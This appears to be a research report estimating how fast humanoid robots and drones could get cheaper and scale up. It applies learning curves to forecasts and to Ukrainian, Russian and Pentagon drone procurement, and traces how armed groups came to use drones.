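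Todd counts doublings of yearly output, whereas an experience curve uses cumulative production. The two methods agree when output grows steadily, because both totals grow by the same factor, but they differ when output jumps. Suppose makers have built 100,000 humanoids so far and then produce 10 million in a single year. Yearly output may have risen a thousandfold, but cumulative production has risen only about a hundredfold, so the cost falls to $22,600 instead of $10,700. Once output levels off, Todd's method understates the fall in cost, because cumulative production keeps growing and costs keep falling.

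The learning rate matters more. Todd chose 20% as the middle of a range from 5 to 40% in other industries, but Unitree's accounts suggest anything from almost nothing to about 15% for humanoids. Starting from $100,000, the cost would be:

| Learning rate | After ten doublings | At a billion robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $48,000 | $30,000 |
| 15% | $20,000 | $6,700 |
| 20% | $10,700 | $2,500 |

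The bottom row shows that if the learning rate really is 20%, Todd can get to a $2,000 robot without a separate argument about materials. The materials argument is weak by itself, because precision parts cost far more per kilogram than car bodies. A car that costs $10,000 to make costs about $7 per kilogram. Roland Berger expects the parts of an advanced humanoid to cost $11,000 in 2035, or around $150 per kilogram.

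Todd's hourly cost also leaves out supervision, which at the $6 an hour used in the earlier cost example would cost several times as much as everything else combined. Todd says the estimate is for robots that can replace workers, and that clumsier ones would sell less. The estimate of a billion robots therefore depends on software that does not exist yet.

### Factories and gearboxes

Weight is a poor guide to how many robots a car factory could make. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that a humanoid factory can produce about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, compared with 0.1 vehicles for a car factory. At that density, the world's car factories would make about 80 million humanoids a year if they stopped making cars, which is a tenth of Todd's figure. The estimate is rough because it relies on Agility Robotics' target for a factory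 that currently makes at most 500 robots a year.

Gearboxes are a tighter limit. Denain and Rivière put world output at about 3 million precision planetary gearboxes and 2 million cycloidal ones a year. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal gearboxes, so a year's output would be enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. A billion robots would take 2,000 times as many. A reader of Todd's original post objected that suppliers hold up production more often than factories do, and the gearbox figures support this. The reader also guessed, without offering data, that scaling up would take 20 years.

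Gearbox makers can expand because their work doesn't require clean rooms, though it does require tolerances of micrometres. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans. If demand surged, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible.

New factories also take time to build. Even a rushed project takes 6 to 9 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an existing car plant can take only 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Once a plant is running, output can rise quickly. Robotics and Automation News reports that the American company Figure went from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, although up to a fifth of its robots still failed their first inspection.

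The best precedents for a sudden surge in production come from wartime. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with huge government spending.

Denain and Rivière combine these constraints in a scenario where robots become able to do most manual tasks and demand surges at the end of 2027. They find that by the end of 2030, annual production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would need unusual luck. These are estimates of what industry could make if buyers wanted it, with ordinary engineers and managers in charge.

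Todd gives a slower scenario in case car factories prove unsuitable. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year would take 17 years if output doubled every year, or 44 years if it grew by 30% a year, a rate many large companies have sustained.

### Could advanced AI shorten the build-out?

Todd guesses, without modelling it, that superintelligent AI could make the scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than past ones, which would cut it from 17 years to between 2 and 9. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quickly could robots scale up?* guessed, also without a model, that production would reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence.

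*The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, tries to calculate how fast robots could spread. It describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots, and eventually very small machines do the building. The central quantity is how long the number of robots takes to double, and the most recent doubling took six years.

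Forethought estimates the initial doubling time of self-replicating robots in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and abundant AI to control it:

- **From factory output.** American manufacturers produce about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of physical capital, so the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Better management by AI might make it two to four times more productive, which brings the doubling time to a year or less.
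- **From a robot's earnings.** A robot that works around the clock at twice the average worker's pace would do $240,000 of work a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. New factories cost more than rented space, and rushing their construction costs more still, so Forethought lengthens this to about a year.

The article concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years", a more cautious estimate than either calculation gives. That caution seems right because the earnings method values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if robots were that plentiful.

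Forethought expects the doublings to speed up as robots get cheaper to make. It estimates that the number of robots must double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the growth rate is inversely proportional to a robot's cost, this corresponds to learning rates between 50% and 13%, and the central value of three doublings to 21%. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, by a percentage equal to the learning rate, so the total time for all future doublings is

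total time = first doubling time / learning rate

If the first doubling takes one year and the learning rate is 20%, the formula gives infinitely many robots after five years, so physical limits would have to slow growth before then. At a learning rate of 7%, the formula reaches infinity after 14 years. Forethought also warns that factories, machines or infrastructure with a lower learning rate could slow the whole process.

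In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses official tables of what 402 American industries buy from each other to model an economy in which robots and computers replace every worker. Such an economy could double its output about once a year if it reinvested everything, but today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow that fast at first. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* projects that, if machinery runs day and night, the number of robots will pass 20 million around the fourth year after full automation and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth.

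The same model gives reason to doubt Todd's argument about reusing car factories. In the model, reusing existing buildings and equipment speeds up growth by a few months at most, because people still need most of what these produce, and much of the rest is housing.

In the model in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the price of robots matters much less than whether they can do the work. The paper assumes $30,000 per robot. Making both robots and computing ten times as expensive only lengthens the doubling time from about 1.2 years to just over two.

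AI can shorten construction only so far. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* assumes that AI eliminates regulatory delays and that robots build around the clock, but concrete still has to set and new production lines still need adjustment. A simple version of its model shows the effect. If capital would grow at a rate r without delays, and each new factory takes τ years to start producing, the actual growth rate g satisfies

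g = r × e^(−g×τ)

With r at 0.7 a year and a delay of six months, capital doubles in 1.3 years, compared with one year if there were no delay. If AI doubled r and the delay stayed the same, the growth rate would rise by only about two-thirds.

The economists Jones and Tonetti expect automation to speed up growth much more slowly. In their model, output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, because the tasks that still need people limit growth. Binder replies that if one task in 20 still needed people, workers could move to it from the other 19, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. They disagree mainly about how soon AI can do nearly everything, which can't be determined from a cost curve. Jones and Tonetti's figures are preliminary, since they used ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation.

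### What banks and consultancies expect

Commercial forecasts for 2035 differ by a factor of more than 40. Dividing each forecast of revenue by the number of robots gives the average price it implies:

| Forecast | Humanoids a year in 2035 | Implied price |
|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis | 700,000 | $21,000 |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.4 million | $27,000 |
| Roland Berger, baseline | 10 million | $30,000 |
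| Roland Berger, optimistic | 30 million | $25,000 |

The forecasts imply almost the same robot prices, and the one with the lowest price has the fewest robots. The forecasters evidently disagree about what robots will be able to do and who will want them, but hardly at all about what they will cost.

Controls, Drives and Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) reports that Interact Analysis doesn't expect the turning point until 2032, because most current demand comes from subsidies, partnerships and small trials. Goldman Sachs (2024) quadrupled its forecast for 2035 to 1.4 million humanoids, citing faster progress in AI and cheaper materials. It seems to have kept that number. In *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (2026), it expects Korean supply chains to support 412,000 humanoids in 2035, or 30% of the world total, which implies about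 1.4 million worldwide.

Roland Berger's baseline forecast rises from 1 million humanoids a year in 2030 to 30 million in 2040 and 100 million in 2050, and its optimistic case reaches 200 million. The company bases its forecast partly on how quickly supply chains grew in other industries. It also expects an operating cost of $2 an hour and a shrinking workforce in many countries. But it estimates that robots need another 5 to 10 years to cope with open-ended surroundings, so a delay in software could push back the whole schedule.

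Even forecasts for the current year have missed badly. In January 2026 Morgan Stanley expected China to ship 14,000 humanoids that year, but it later raised the figure to 28,000 and then to 50,000 (Global Times, *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*, 2026). Forecasts for industrial arms were too high instead, so there is no consistent bias to correct for.

### Can falling prices sustain growth by themselves?

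Cheaper robots sell better, and higher sales make robots cheaper. The following derivation is original and shows when this loop is strong enough to sustain rapid growth. Let X be cumulative production, and suppose that cost follows Wright's law and price stays proportional to cost:

cost = a × X^(−b)

Suppose also that yearly sales depend on cost through the price elasticity of demand, e:

yearly sales = m × cost^(−e)

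Here m stands for everything else that affects demand, above all how useful the robots are. Yearly sales are the rate at which X grows, so substituting the first equation into the second gives

dX/dt = K × X^(b×e), where K = m × a^(−e)

If b × e is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and X eventually rises in proportion to t^(1/(1 − b×e)). At exactly 1 growth is exponential. Above 1 it keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. For price alone to sustain exponential growth, e must therefore be at least 1/b:

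| Learning rate | b | Elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.10 | 9.6 |
| 15% | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 29%, as for RoboSense's lidar | 0.49 | 2.0 |

The best published estimate of e for robots is about half of what a 20% learning rate requires. In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022) used Japanese data on industrial robots from 1978 to 2017. Welding robots got cheaper faster than assembly robots, so car makers, who do a lot of welding, saw a larger price decline than electronics makers. Comparing 13 industries, they found that a 1% lower price went with 1.54% more robots. The standard error of that estimate implies a 95% range of roughly 1.0 to 2.1, and their other specifications gave estimates from 1.18 to 1.85.

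This estimate may be too high to use in the formula, because the robots that got cheaper probably also became more capable, and the data can't separate the two effects. It also describes the number of robots in use, while yearly sales can respond more strongly for a while, as factories build up to the number they want, and then drop back. Humanoids may differ from welding arms. Demand could also jump when a robot first becomes cheaper than a worker, so e need not stay constant.

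Factories, however, respond to the cost of the whole job. In the earlier example of a $25,000 humanoid, hardware and maintenance made up a third of the cost of an hour's work. At that share, a demand elasticity of 3.1 with respect to the robot's price would require an elasticity of over 9 with respect to the hourly cost.

The formula estimates how far falling prices alone could raise humanoid sales. At the third-quarter pace, shipments for 2026 should total about 55,000, which would bring cumulative production to about 75,000. With K fixed and e at 1.54, yearly sales in 2035 would be around 80,000 at a learning rate of 7% and 230,000 at 20%. Even with e at 2.1, the top of the estimated range, sales at the 20% learning rate would reach only about 620,000.

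Better software can drive growth where falling prices can't, because it raises K. A robot that learns to unload lorries as well as sort parcels attracts new buyers at the same price. If K grows at a steady rate, production eventually follows the growth formula from Nordhaus's model. If e is 1.54, falling prices then roughly double the growth that comes from improved ability when the learning rate is 20%, but add only a fifth to it when the rate is 7%.

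Deployment might also improve the software. Goldman Sachs considers the shortage of physical training data the main bottleneck and expects robots in use to supply more data. If K grew in proportion to X^g, growth would be exponential once b×e + g reached 1. At a 20% learning rate, g would have to be about 0.5, meaning that ten times as many robots would make demand about three times as high at any given price. No good estimate of g exists, and data from a robot that greets visitors at a theme park probably does little to improve warehouse robots.

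### Three cases for 2035

The three cases below start from 55,000 humanoids made in 2026, 75,000 ever made and an average price of $25,000. In the low case, output grows 30% a year, which Todd gives as a sustained rate for large companies. In the high case, output doubles every year, as Tesla's car production did in its fastest years. The middle case lies between them. The number of robots in use is based on an assumed life of three years each.

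| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 7% | 15% | 20% |
| Yearly growth in output | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Humanoids made in 2035 | 580,000 | 3.8 million | 28 million |
| Range if output is off by a factor of 5 | 0.1–2.9 million | 0.8–19 million | 6–140 million |
| In use at the end of 2035 | 1.4 million | 7.6 million | 49 million |
| Average price in 2035 | $17,000 | $7,900 | $3,000 |
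| 95% range for the price | $6,500–47,000 | $3,000–21,000 | $1,100–7,900 |
| Growth in demand needed at a constant price | 6-fold | 12-fold | 19-fold |

The factor of 5 for output is a judgement based on ARK Invest's forecast for industrial arms, which was too high by slightly more than a factor of 5 after eight years. The price range comes from the error formula for cost curves, assuming yearly noise of 10% and five yearly changes in the data. Humanoids have only about two usable changes so far, which would widen the range from a factor of 2.7 to about 4. The $3,000 in the high case is probably too low because it does not account for mature parts falling in price more slowly.

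The bottom row of the table, which uses an elasticity of 1.54, shows how much growth depends on what robots can do. In the middle case, output grows 69-fold, but the lower price accounts for only a sixfold increase. The remaining factor of twelve has to come from robots that do more kinds of work, do it more reliably, or reach buyers who would not consider one today. Even in the high case, price accounts for only about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

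Factory capacity is unlikely to limit the number of robots this decade. The high case requires about 880,000 humanoids in 2030, fewer than Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a surge in demand. By 2035, the high case would require more than 50 times today's supply of precision gearboxes, so suppliers would have to start expanding years before the orders arrived.

The middle case seems the most plausible if robots gradually become reliable enough for a wider range of warehouse and factory jobs. None of the three cases accounts for AI that can do all human cognitive work. If such AI automated the whole economy at the end of 2027, more than 20 million robots would be working in the United States alone by about the end of 2031, according to Binder's model. In the high case, the number of robots working worldwide reaches 20 million in 2034.

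## How cheap have drones become, and what made them cheap?

Small drones are already far cheaper and more numerous than humanoids are likely to be by 2035. A good camera drone costs about $300, and Ukraine's army obtained 3 million FPV drones in 2025 at a typical price of $300 to $400. They are cheap mainly because phone makers and hobbyists had already created mass markets for the parts. Wartime production multiplied the number of drones but seems to have lowered the cost of each one only slightly. Drones made without Chinese parts still cost several times as much.

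### Phone parts and consumer drones

A quadcopter has very few precision parts. It climbs, tilts and turns by changing the speed of four small motors, each of which drives a propeller without a gearbox. It is unstable, so a computer has to read motion sensors hundreds of times a second and correct the motors. For a long time, sensors and computers light enough to fly were expensive.

Smartphones changed that because they use similar parts. Discover's *Will Amateur-Controlled Drones Take Over the Skies?* reports that Chris Anderson, then editor of Wired, argued that drones would improve at the pace of digital electronics because phone makers were buying the same sensors, optics, batteries and processors in huge numbers. The Linux Foundation recounts that Anderson got the idea after building a drone with his children from Lego and off-the-shelf parts. The motors came from the established market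 for model aircraft.

The Chinese company DJI turned these parts into a mass product. These are its American launch prices, without adjustment for inflation:

| Drone | Launch | Price | Flight time | Camera and sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom | January 2013 | $679 | 10–15 min | No camera |
| Phantom 2 Vision | October 2013 | $1,199 | 25 min | HD camera |
| Mavic Pro | September 2016 | $999 | 27 min | 4K camera, forward obstacle sensing |
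| Mavic Mini | October 2019 | $399 | 30 min | 2.7K camera |
| Mavic 3 | November 2021 | $2,199 | 46 min | Larger camera sensor, obstacle sensing all round |
| Mini 4K | April 2024 | $299 | 31 min | 4K camera |

Dividing price by flight time gives a crude performance-adjusted price. The Phantom 2 Vision cost $48 per minute of flight and the Mini 4K less than $10, a decline of 80%, or about 14% a year. The Mini has a much better camera, but it weighs about a fifth as much and handles wind less well, so part of the saving came from making a smaller machine.

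DJI's top models did not get cheaper per minute of flight time. The Mavic 3 cost $48 per minute, the same as the Phantom 2 Vision eight years earlier, because DJI used cheaper electronics to add better cameras and obstacle sensing instead of cutting the price. Consumer drones therefore became 80% cheaper only for buyers who didn't want those additions.

### Ukraine's FPV drones

Ukraine's output of FPV drones grew at least 600-fold in three years, from 3,000–5,000 in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025, according to the website Just Security. The table combines these figures with official ones. The count for all drone types comes from *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). The FPV estimate for 2024 is based on the defence minister's statement that the army obtained almost two and a half times as many FPV drones in 2025 as in 2024 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed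 Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*).

| Year | FPV drones | Military drones of all types |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 | – |
| 2023 | – | 800,000 |
| 2024 | about 1.2 million | 2.2 million |
| 2025 | 3 million | at least 4 million |
| 2026 | capacity for more than 8 million | 7 million planned |

Prices are much less well documented. News reports in 2023 commonly put an FPV drone at $400 to $500, and Just Security gives $300 to $400. Vector's *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (April 2026) puts drones with 10-inch propellers at 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias, or roughly $230 to $800, depending on configuration. The 2026 range is wider than any change between years, so these data aren't enough to calculate a proper learning rate.

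They do allow an upper limit. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, cumulative production doubled at least ten times. At a learning rate of 20%, a drone that cost $350 in 2025 would have cost more than $3,000 in 2022. Racing drones of similar size already sold for a few hundred dollars before the war, so the true rate must be far lower. Even if an FPV drone cost $700 in 2022, the learning rate would be

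1 − (350 / 700)^(1/10) ≈ 7%

This may still be consistent with the theory that simple, standardised products get cheaper fastest, because most of an FPV drone's parts were mature before Ukraine built its first thousand. Their costs had already fallen over many years of making phones and model aircraft, and a count of Ukrainian drones leaves out that earlier production. The drones have also improved. Some now carry night cameras, or trail an optical fibre that carries the control signal so that jammers can't block it. The price adjusted for performance has therefore probably fallen, though nobody has measured by how much.

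Drone prices depend heavily on Chinese suppliers. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that both Ukraine and Russia build millions of drones a year from cheap, mass-produced Chinese components. Vector counts the Chinese New Year, when Chinese factories close, among the hidden costs of production. Ukraine has started making more of the components itself, according to *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026). Domestic production makes supply safer but not necessarily cheaper.

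Competition probably lowered prices as well. The Polish research institute OSW (2025) counts 41 new companies in Ukraine's drone industry in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024. More than 160 firms now make FPV drones, so the average firm made fewer than 20,000 in 2025. Splitting production among so many firms limits what each can learn from its own output, but it makes it hard for any of them to earn a high margin.

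The Ukrainian state created most of the demand. Its procurement agency supplied 2.4 million of the 3 million FPV drones the army obtained in 2025. Military need determined the orders, as it did in the Second World War, so the boom is weak evidence of how strongly demand responds to price. Money now limits production more than factory capacity does, since Ukraine could make more than 8 million FPV drones in 2026 but plans only 7 million drones of all types. OSW estimates that a brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month but needs about 2,500. Even at $350 each, 8 million FPV drones would cost $2.8 billion.

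### Russia's Geran-2

The Geran-2 is Russia's version of the Shahed-136, an Iranian one-way attack drone that flies hundreds of kilometres to a fixed target. Russia's cost to produce one appears to have fallen by almost two-thirds in three years, from about $200,000 in 2022 to about $70,000 in 2025, according to NDTV's *Russia Builds Shahed-136 Drones Independently, Tensions With Iran Rise*, which cites CNN.

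But the $200,000 was what Russia paid Iran for the drones, according to a fuller quotation of CNN's Ukrainian intelligence source in Babaiev's *Russia ramps up drone war with more than 6,000 Shaheds monthly*. The later figure is what Russia spends to make them. Most of the apparent decline is therefore Iran's margin, which Russia stopped paying once it had its own factory.

That margin was large. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is committed to advancing drone technology*, leaked documents show that Iran first asked for $375,000 per drone, then agreed to $290,000 each for 2,000 drones or $193,000 each for 6,000. C4ADS's *Airborne Axis* (2025), a study of the same leak, notes that Iran has put its production cost at $30,000 to $50,000 per drone, and that the price probably also covered training, licences and infrastructure. If both order totals include the same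 fixed fee plus a constant price per drone, the fee was about $290 million and each drone cost $144,500, still roughly three times the top of Iran's range.

Estimates of what Russia spends show a much smaller decline, and only after an increase. Russia first planned on $48,000 per drone, but upgrades had raised the cost to about $80,000 by April 2024, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) estimates that the factory at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, had supplied about 4,500 drones by then. UNITED24 Media later reported the downing of the 30,000th. Taking 30,000 as cumulative production when the cost was $70,000 gives 2.74 doublings and

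learning rate = 1 − (70,000 / 80,000)^(1/2.74) ≈ 5%

Production had meanwhile grown fourteenfold, from about 4,700 a year in 2024 to more than 5,500 a month, while the estimated cost fell by only an eighth. The cost decline per doubling of production was close to the 4% that the wartime production study attributes to experience.

The 5% is unreliable, though. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, lists early estimates from $20,000 to $80,000 for the same drone. It also reports that Russia expanded production with African workers and Chinese components, apparently putting quantity before quality. Cheaper labour, cheaper parts and lower quality can all reduce unit cost without anyone learning to build the drone better. The drone also kept changing, as CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*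 describes, so each year's cost is for a somewhat different machine.

By October 2026 the average cost was probably rising again. BlackSeaNews' *Китай допоміг Росії вийти на виробництво щомісяця у Алабузі понад 3000 бензинових* (2026) reports that Alabuga can make over 3,000 petrol-engined drones a month and over 3,500 of the newer jet-powered models. bne IntelliNews' *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* puts a jet engine at $35,000 to $40,000, at least half the estimated cost of a whole Geran-2 in 2025. Russia is paying more for faster drones because Ukraine learned to shoot down the slower ones cheaply, and Wright's law doesn't account for an opponent making the cheaper model obsolete.

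Russia also launches much simpler decoys that cost around $10,000, and the Kyiv Independent reports that they make up roughly 40% of launches. If the rest cost $70,000 each, the average drone launched costs $46,000, a third less than a Geran-2. Including decoys in the average creates a false price decline, just as mixing small and full-size humanoids does.

Totals for Russian production have the same problem. NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026) gives a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of 10,000 drones a month. Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026) reports an order for more than 100,000 for the year. Both figures are well above Alabuga's reported capacity for Gerans, so they probably include decoys and drones from other factories.

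### Interceptor drones

Ukraine responded with interceptors, small drones that fly into the attacking ones. Ukrainian companies made 100,000 interceptors in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, and production capacity grew eightfold. By early 2026 they were making up to 1,000 a day, and Just Security reports that interceptors accounted for 70% of the Shaheds brought down around Kyiv in February.

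The best-documented price is $15,000 for the Merops, an American interceptor drone. Livingstone (2026) reports this price in *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything*, and says the US Army bought 13,000 of them in eight days after Iran began launching drones at American positions. That order would have cost $195 million, enough to buy fewer than 65 Patriot missiles at over $3 million each. Ukrainian interceptors are cheaper, and news reports have put well-known models at about $1,000 to $3,000.

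Army Secretary Dan Driscoll defended the price of the Merops interceptor as a fraction of what a Shahed costs. At $15,000, Merops costs about a fifth as much as a Shahed if a Shahed costs $70,000, but three-quarters as much at the lowest published estimate of $20,000. At that lower estimate, an interceptor that misses half the time would cost more per Shahed destroyed than the Shahed itself. Against a $10,000 decoy, a $15,000 interceptor costs more than its target even if it never misses, while a $2,500 one can miss several times before the defender spends more than the attacker. A difference of a few thousand dollars, though trivial next to the price of a missile, can therefore decide which side spends more.

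There is no consistent price series for interceptors, so their learning rate is unknown. It may soon be possible to estimate it, because cumulative production would more than quadruple if Ukraine kept making 1,000 interceptors a day throughout 2026.

### The price of onboard automation

Some automation is now very cheap. DJI's Neo, launched in September 2024 at $199, can take off from a hand, follow its owner, film and land without a controller. It does this in open surroundings where a mistake usually breaks nothing more than a propeller. The Geran-2's automation is more limited, since it can fly a preset route to fixed coordinates without having to recognise anything.

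Automation for military FPV drones usually covers only the last part of the flight. A pilot flies the drone to the area and picks the target, which is the most important decision. Software then holds the course if the radio link fails. If the software takes over for the last 500 metres of a 10-kilometre flight, the pilot still controls 95% of the distance.

The price of a guidance kit varies with what its software can do. In 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million for 33,000 kits for Ukraine, or roughly $1,500 each. Adding one to a $350 drone makes the drone more than five times as expensive, so a buyer counting only hardware would want the upgraded drone to achieve as much as five basic ones. Simpler Ukrainian modules reportedly cost much less. The computer and camera are cheap, and much of the rest of the price pays for software. The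 software's cost per drone depends on how many drones use it.

Such drones were still rare in 2024, when Ukraine bought roughly 10,000 with AI features, about half a percent of its output. Their number has certainly grown since, but Ukraine's production figures for 2026 don't separate them from other drones. Official descriptions can make automation sound more common than it is. The War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* describes a plan for more than 200,000 "artificial intelligence-enabled drones". The programme's purchase terms reward automation in the scoring but don't require it, and set the same price with or without it.

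### America's planned cost curve

The Pentagon is buying small one-way attack drones through its Drone Dominance Program. The program is unusual because the government published a cost curve before the industry had followed one. *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025) describes the original plan, which had four phases over two years. Companies compete in a trial called a Gauntlet, and the winners receive orders at a fixed price.

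| | Plan in December 2025 | Terms by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 30,000 drones at $5,000 | about 30,000 ordered |
| Phase II | – | 60,000 at $3,500 or $4,500 |
| Final phase | 150,000 at $2,300 | 150,000 at about $3,000 |
| Total | about 340,000 | more than 200,000 |

Counting only the programme's own drones, the original plan has cumulative production growing from 30,000 to 340,000, or 3.5 doublings, while the price falls 54%. This implies

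learning rate = 1 − (2,300 / 5,000)^(1/3.5) ≈ 20%

The planners had in effect assumed the familiar 20% rate. By June 2026 they had raised the final target price by 30%. The new target implies a rate of about 17% if the total is 200,000 drones, and a lower rate if the total is much higher.

The Phase II price fits the plan so far. The official terms, S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), set $4,500 for each of 30,000 long-range drones and $3,500 for each of 30,000 short-range ones. The average of $4,000 is 20% below the Phase I price and also below the Pentagon's earlier targets of $5,500 and $4,500, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* reports.

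The government set these prices, so they don't show that production costs have fallen. A company that can't build a drone for $4,500 stays out of the competition, accepts a loss or delivers late, so delivery is a better test of the plan than price. Phase I winners were supposed to deliver everything within four and a half months. Roblin found that in late August, after more than five months, the official tracker showed 13,440 of 22,320 drones delivered, and only three of eleven companies had finished. The 22,320 total is also well short of the 30,000 drones that officials say they ordered.

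Performance has improved, at least among the finalists in the Pentagon's Gauntlet competitions. In *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, Harper (2026) quotes officials who say that all 11 models tested at long range in the second Gauntlet flew 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of drones in the first flew 10. Some of that gain comes from selection, because the second competition began with a qualifying round for 79 models and only 23 reached the final.

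Under the terms, the Pentagon also pays a separate price of $3,250 for each munition, so halving the price of a $3,500 drone would lower the combined cost by 26%. Integration costs similarly limit how much a cheaper industrial arm lowers the total cost of installing one.

### Chinese parts and American restrictions

Roblin attributes the late deliveries mainly to a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts made outside China. American law forbids the military to use Chinese versions of these parts in its drones. Phase II tightens the rules on batteries and motors while lowering the price. The Pentagon expects its orders to persuade suppliers to expand. They may well do so, but until then manufacturers have to meet the lower price without the cheapest parts.

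Officials told Inside Unmanned Systems that a spool of optical fibre costs $100 or $1,000, depending on the country it comes from. The Phase II prices for whole drones are about 9 to 15 times what Ukraine pays. That comparison exaggerates the effect of Chinese parts, because the American price also covers control equipment, spares, training and some night-vision cameras, and because American wages are higher and production runs far smaller. The estimated cost of a humanoid was nearly three times as high without Chinese suppliers. The like-for-like gap for drones may be similar, but no published breakdown shows whether it is. Roblin writes that American unit costs are approaching those in Ukraine and Russia. If so, the Phase II prices don't yet reflect it.

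China also introduced export controls on certain drones and components in September 2023. Estonian intelligence finds that private Chinese companies have continued to supply Russia covertly, and that up to 80% of the sanctioned Western components Russia obtains arrive through China. Such controls add middlemen and delay, but Russia's output still grew several-fold.

American companies have been more exposed to cuts in Chinese supply. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American maker of small drones. Skydio depended on a Chinese battery supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone.

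The United States has also restricted the drones themselves. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones and their critical components to a list that blocks approval of new models, though shops could keep selling already-approved models. The government has since placed heavy tariffs on Chinese drones. DJI, the world's largest drone maker, had already left the United States out of the launch of its Mavic 4 Pro in May 2025. American buyers may therefore gain little from DJI's further progress and will depend on how quickly a much smaller domestic industry can lower its costs. Euromaidan Press cites a Bloomberg figure of 100,000 American combat drones a year, which Ukraine's factories could match in less than a week at their stated capacity.

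## How soon after drones became cheap did armed groups use them?

Islamic State started flying drones in 2013, the year DJI launched its $679 Phantom, and first killed with one in October 2016. Many other groups took much longer. Armed groups in the Sahel and Colombia began regular drone attacks only around 2024, about a decade after they could have bought similar drones. First-person-view (FPV) drones spread faster, reaching groups in West Africa within about two years of their mass use in Ukraine. Low prices let many groups buy drones, but wars, sponsors and contacts with experienced users better explain when each group began attacking with them.

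### State-supplied drones came first

Armed groups wanted drones long before they were cheap. *Off the Shelf* (Chávez and Swed, 2020) reports that the Jewish Defense League discussed using a "drone airplane" against a Soviet mission in New York in 1973, and that the Colombian army seized nine drones from the FARC guerrillas in 2002. In 2011 Libyan rebels bought a small Canadian surveillance drone and used it to watch enemy positions.

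*Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) describes the first recorded attack, in 2006, when Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors and supplies, sent three armed drones from Lebanon towards Israel. Israeli jets shot down all three. Hezbollah therefore had armed drones more than six years before the Phantom went on sale. The next recorded attack came in 2014, when Hezbollah bombed a rival group in Syria.

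The Houthis in Yemen, also backed by Iran, became the most frequent users. Haugstvedt attributes 431 attacks to them by the end of 2023. One, in January 2019, killed at least six soldiers at a military parade, including Yemen's chief of military intelligence. That September, an attack on Saudi oil facilities interrupted about 5% of the world's daily oil supply. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but the American and Saudi governments blamed Iran.

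Groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9% (about 605) of the 1,122 attacks in Haugstvedt's data. Islamic State carried out another 257, and all other groups together carried out only about 260 in 18 years. Cheap consumer drones can therefore account for at most about half of the attacks recorded up to 2023, not counting those in which Iranian-backed groups such as Hamas also used commercial models.

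### Islamic State's rise and collapse

Islamic State had no state sponsor and relied on commercial drones, especially the Phantom. For about three years it used them mainly to watch its enemies and film propaganda. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) dates the group's first killing by drone to October 2016, when a drone with a hidden explosive killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. That was three years and nine months after the Phantom's launch. In January 2017 the group released a video of its drones dropping bombs.

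Islamic State's campaign then grew quickly, reaching between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria by spring 2017. Rassler finds that this probably took at least a year of planning. The group had bought equipment from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries and ran its manufacturing centrally. General Raymond Thomas, the head of American special operations, recalled a day when about 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped.

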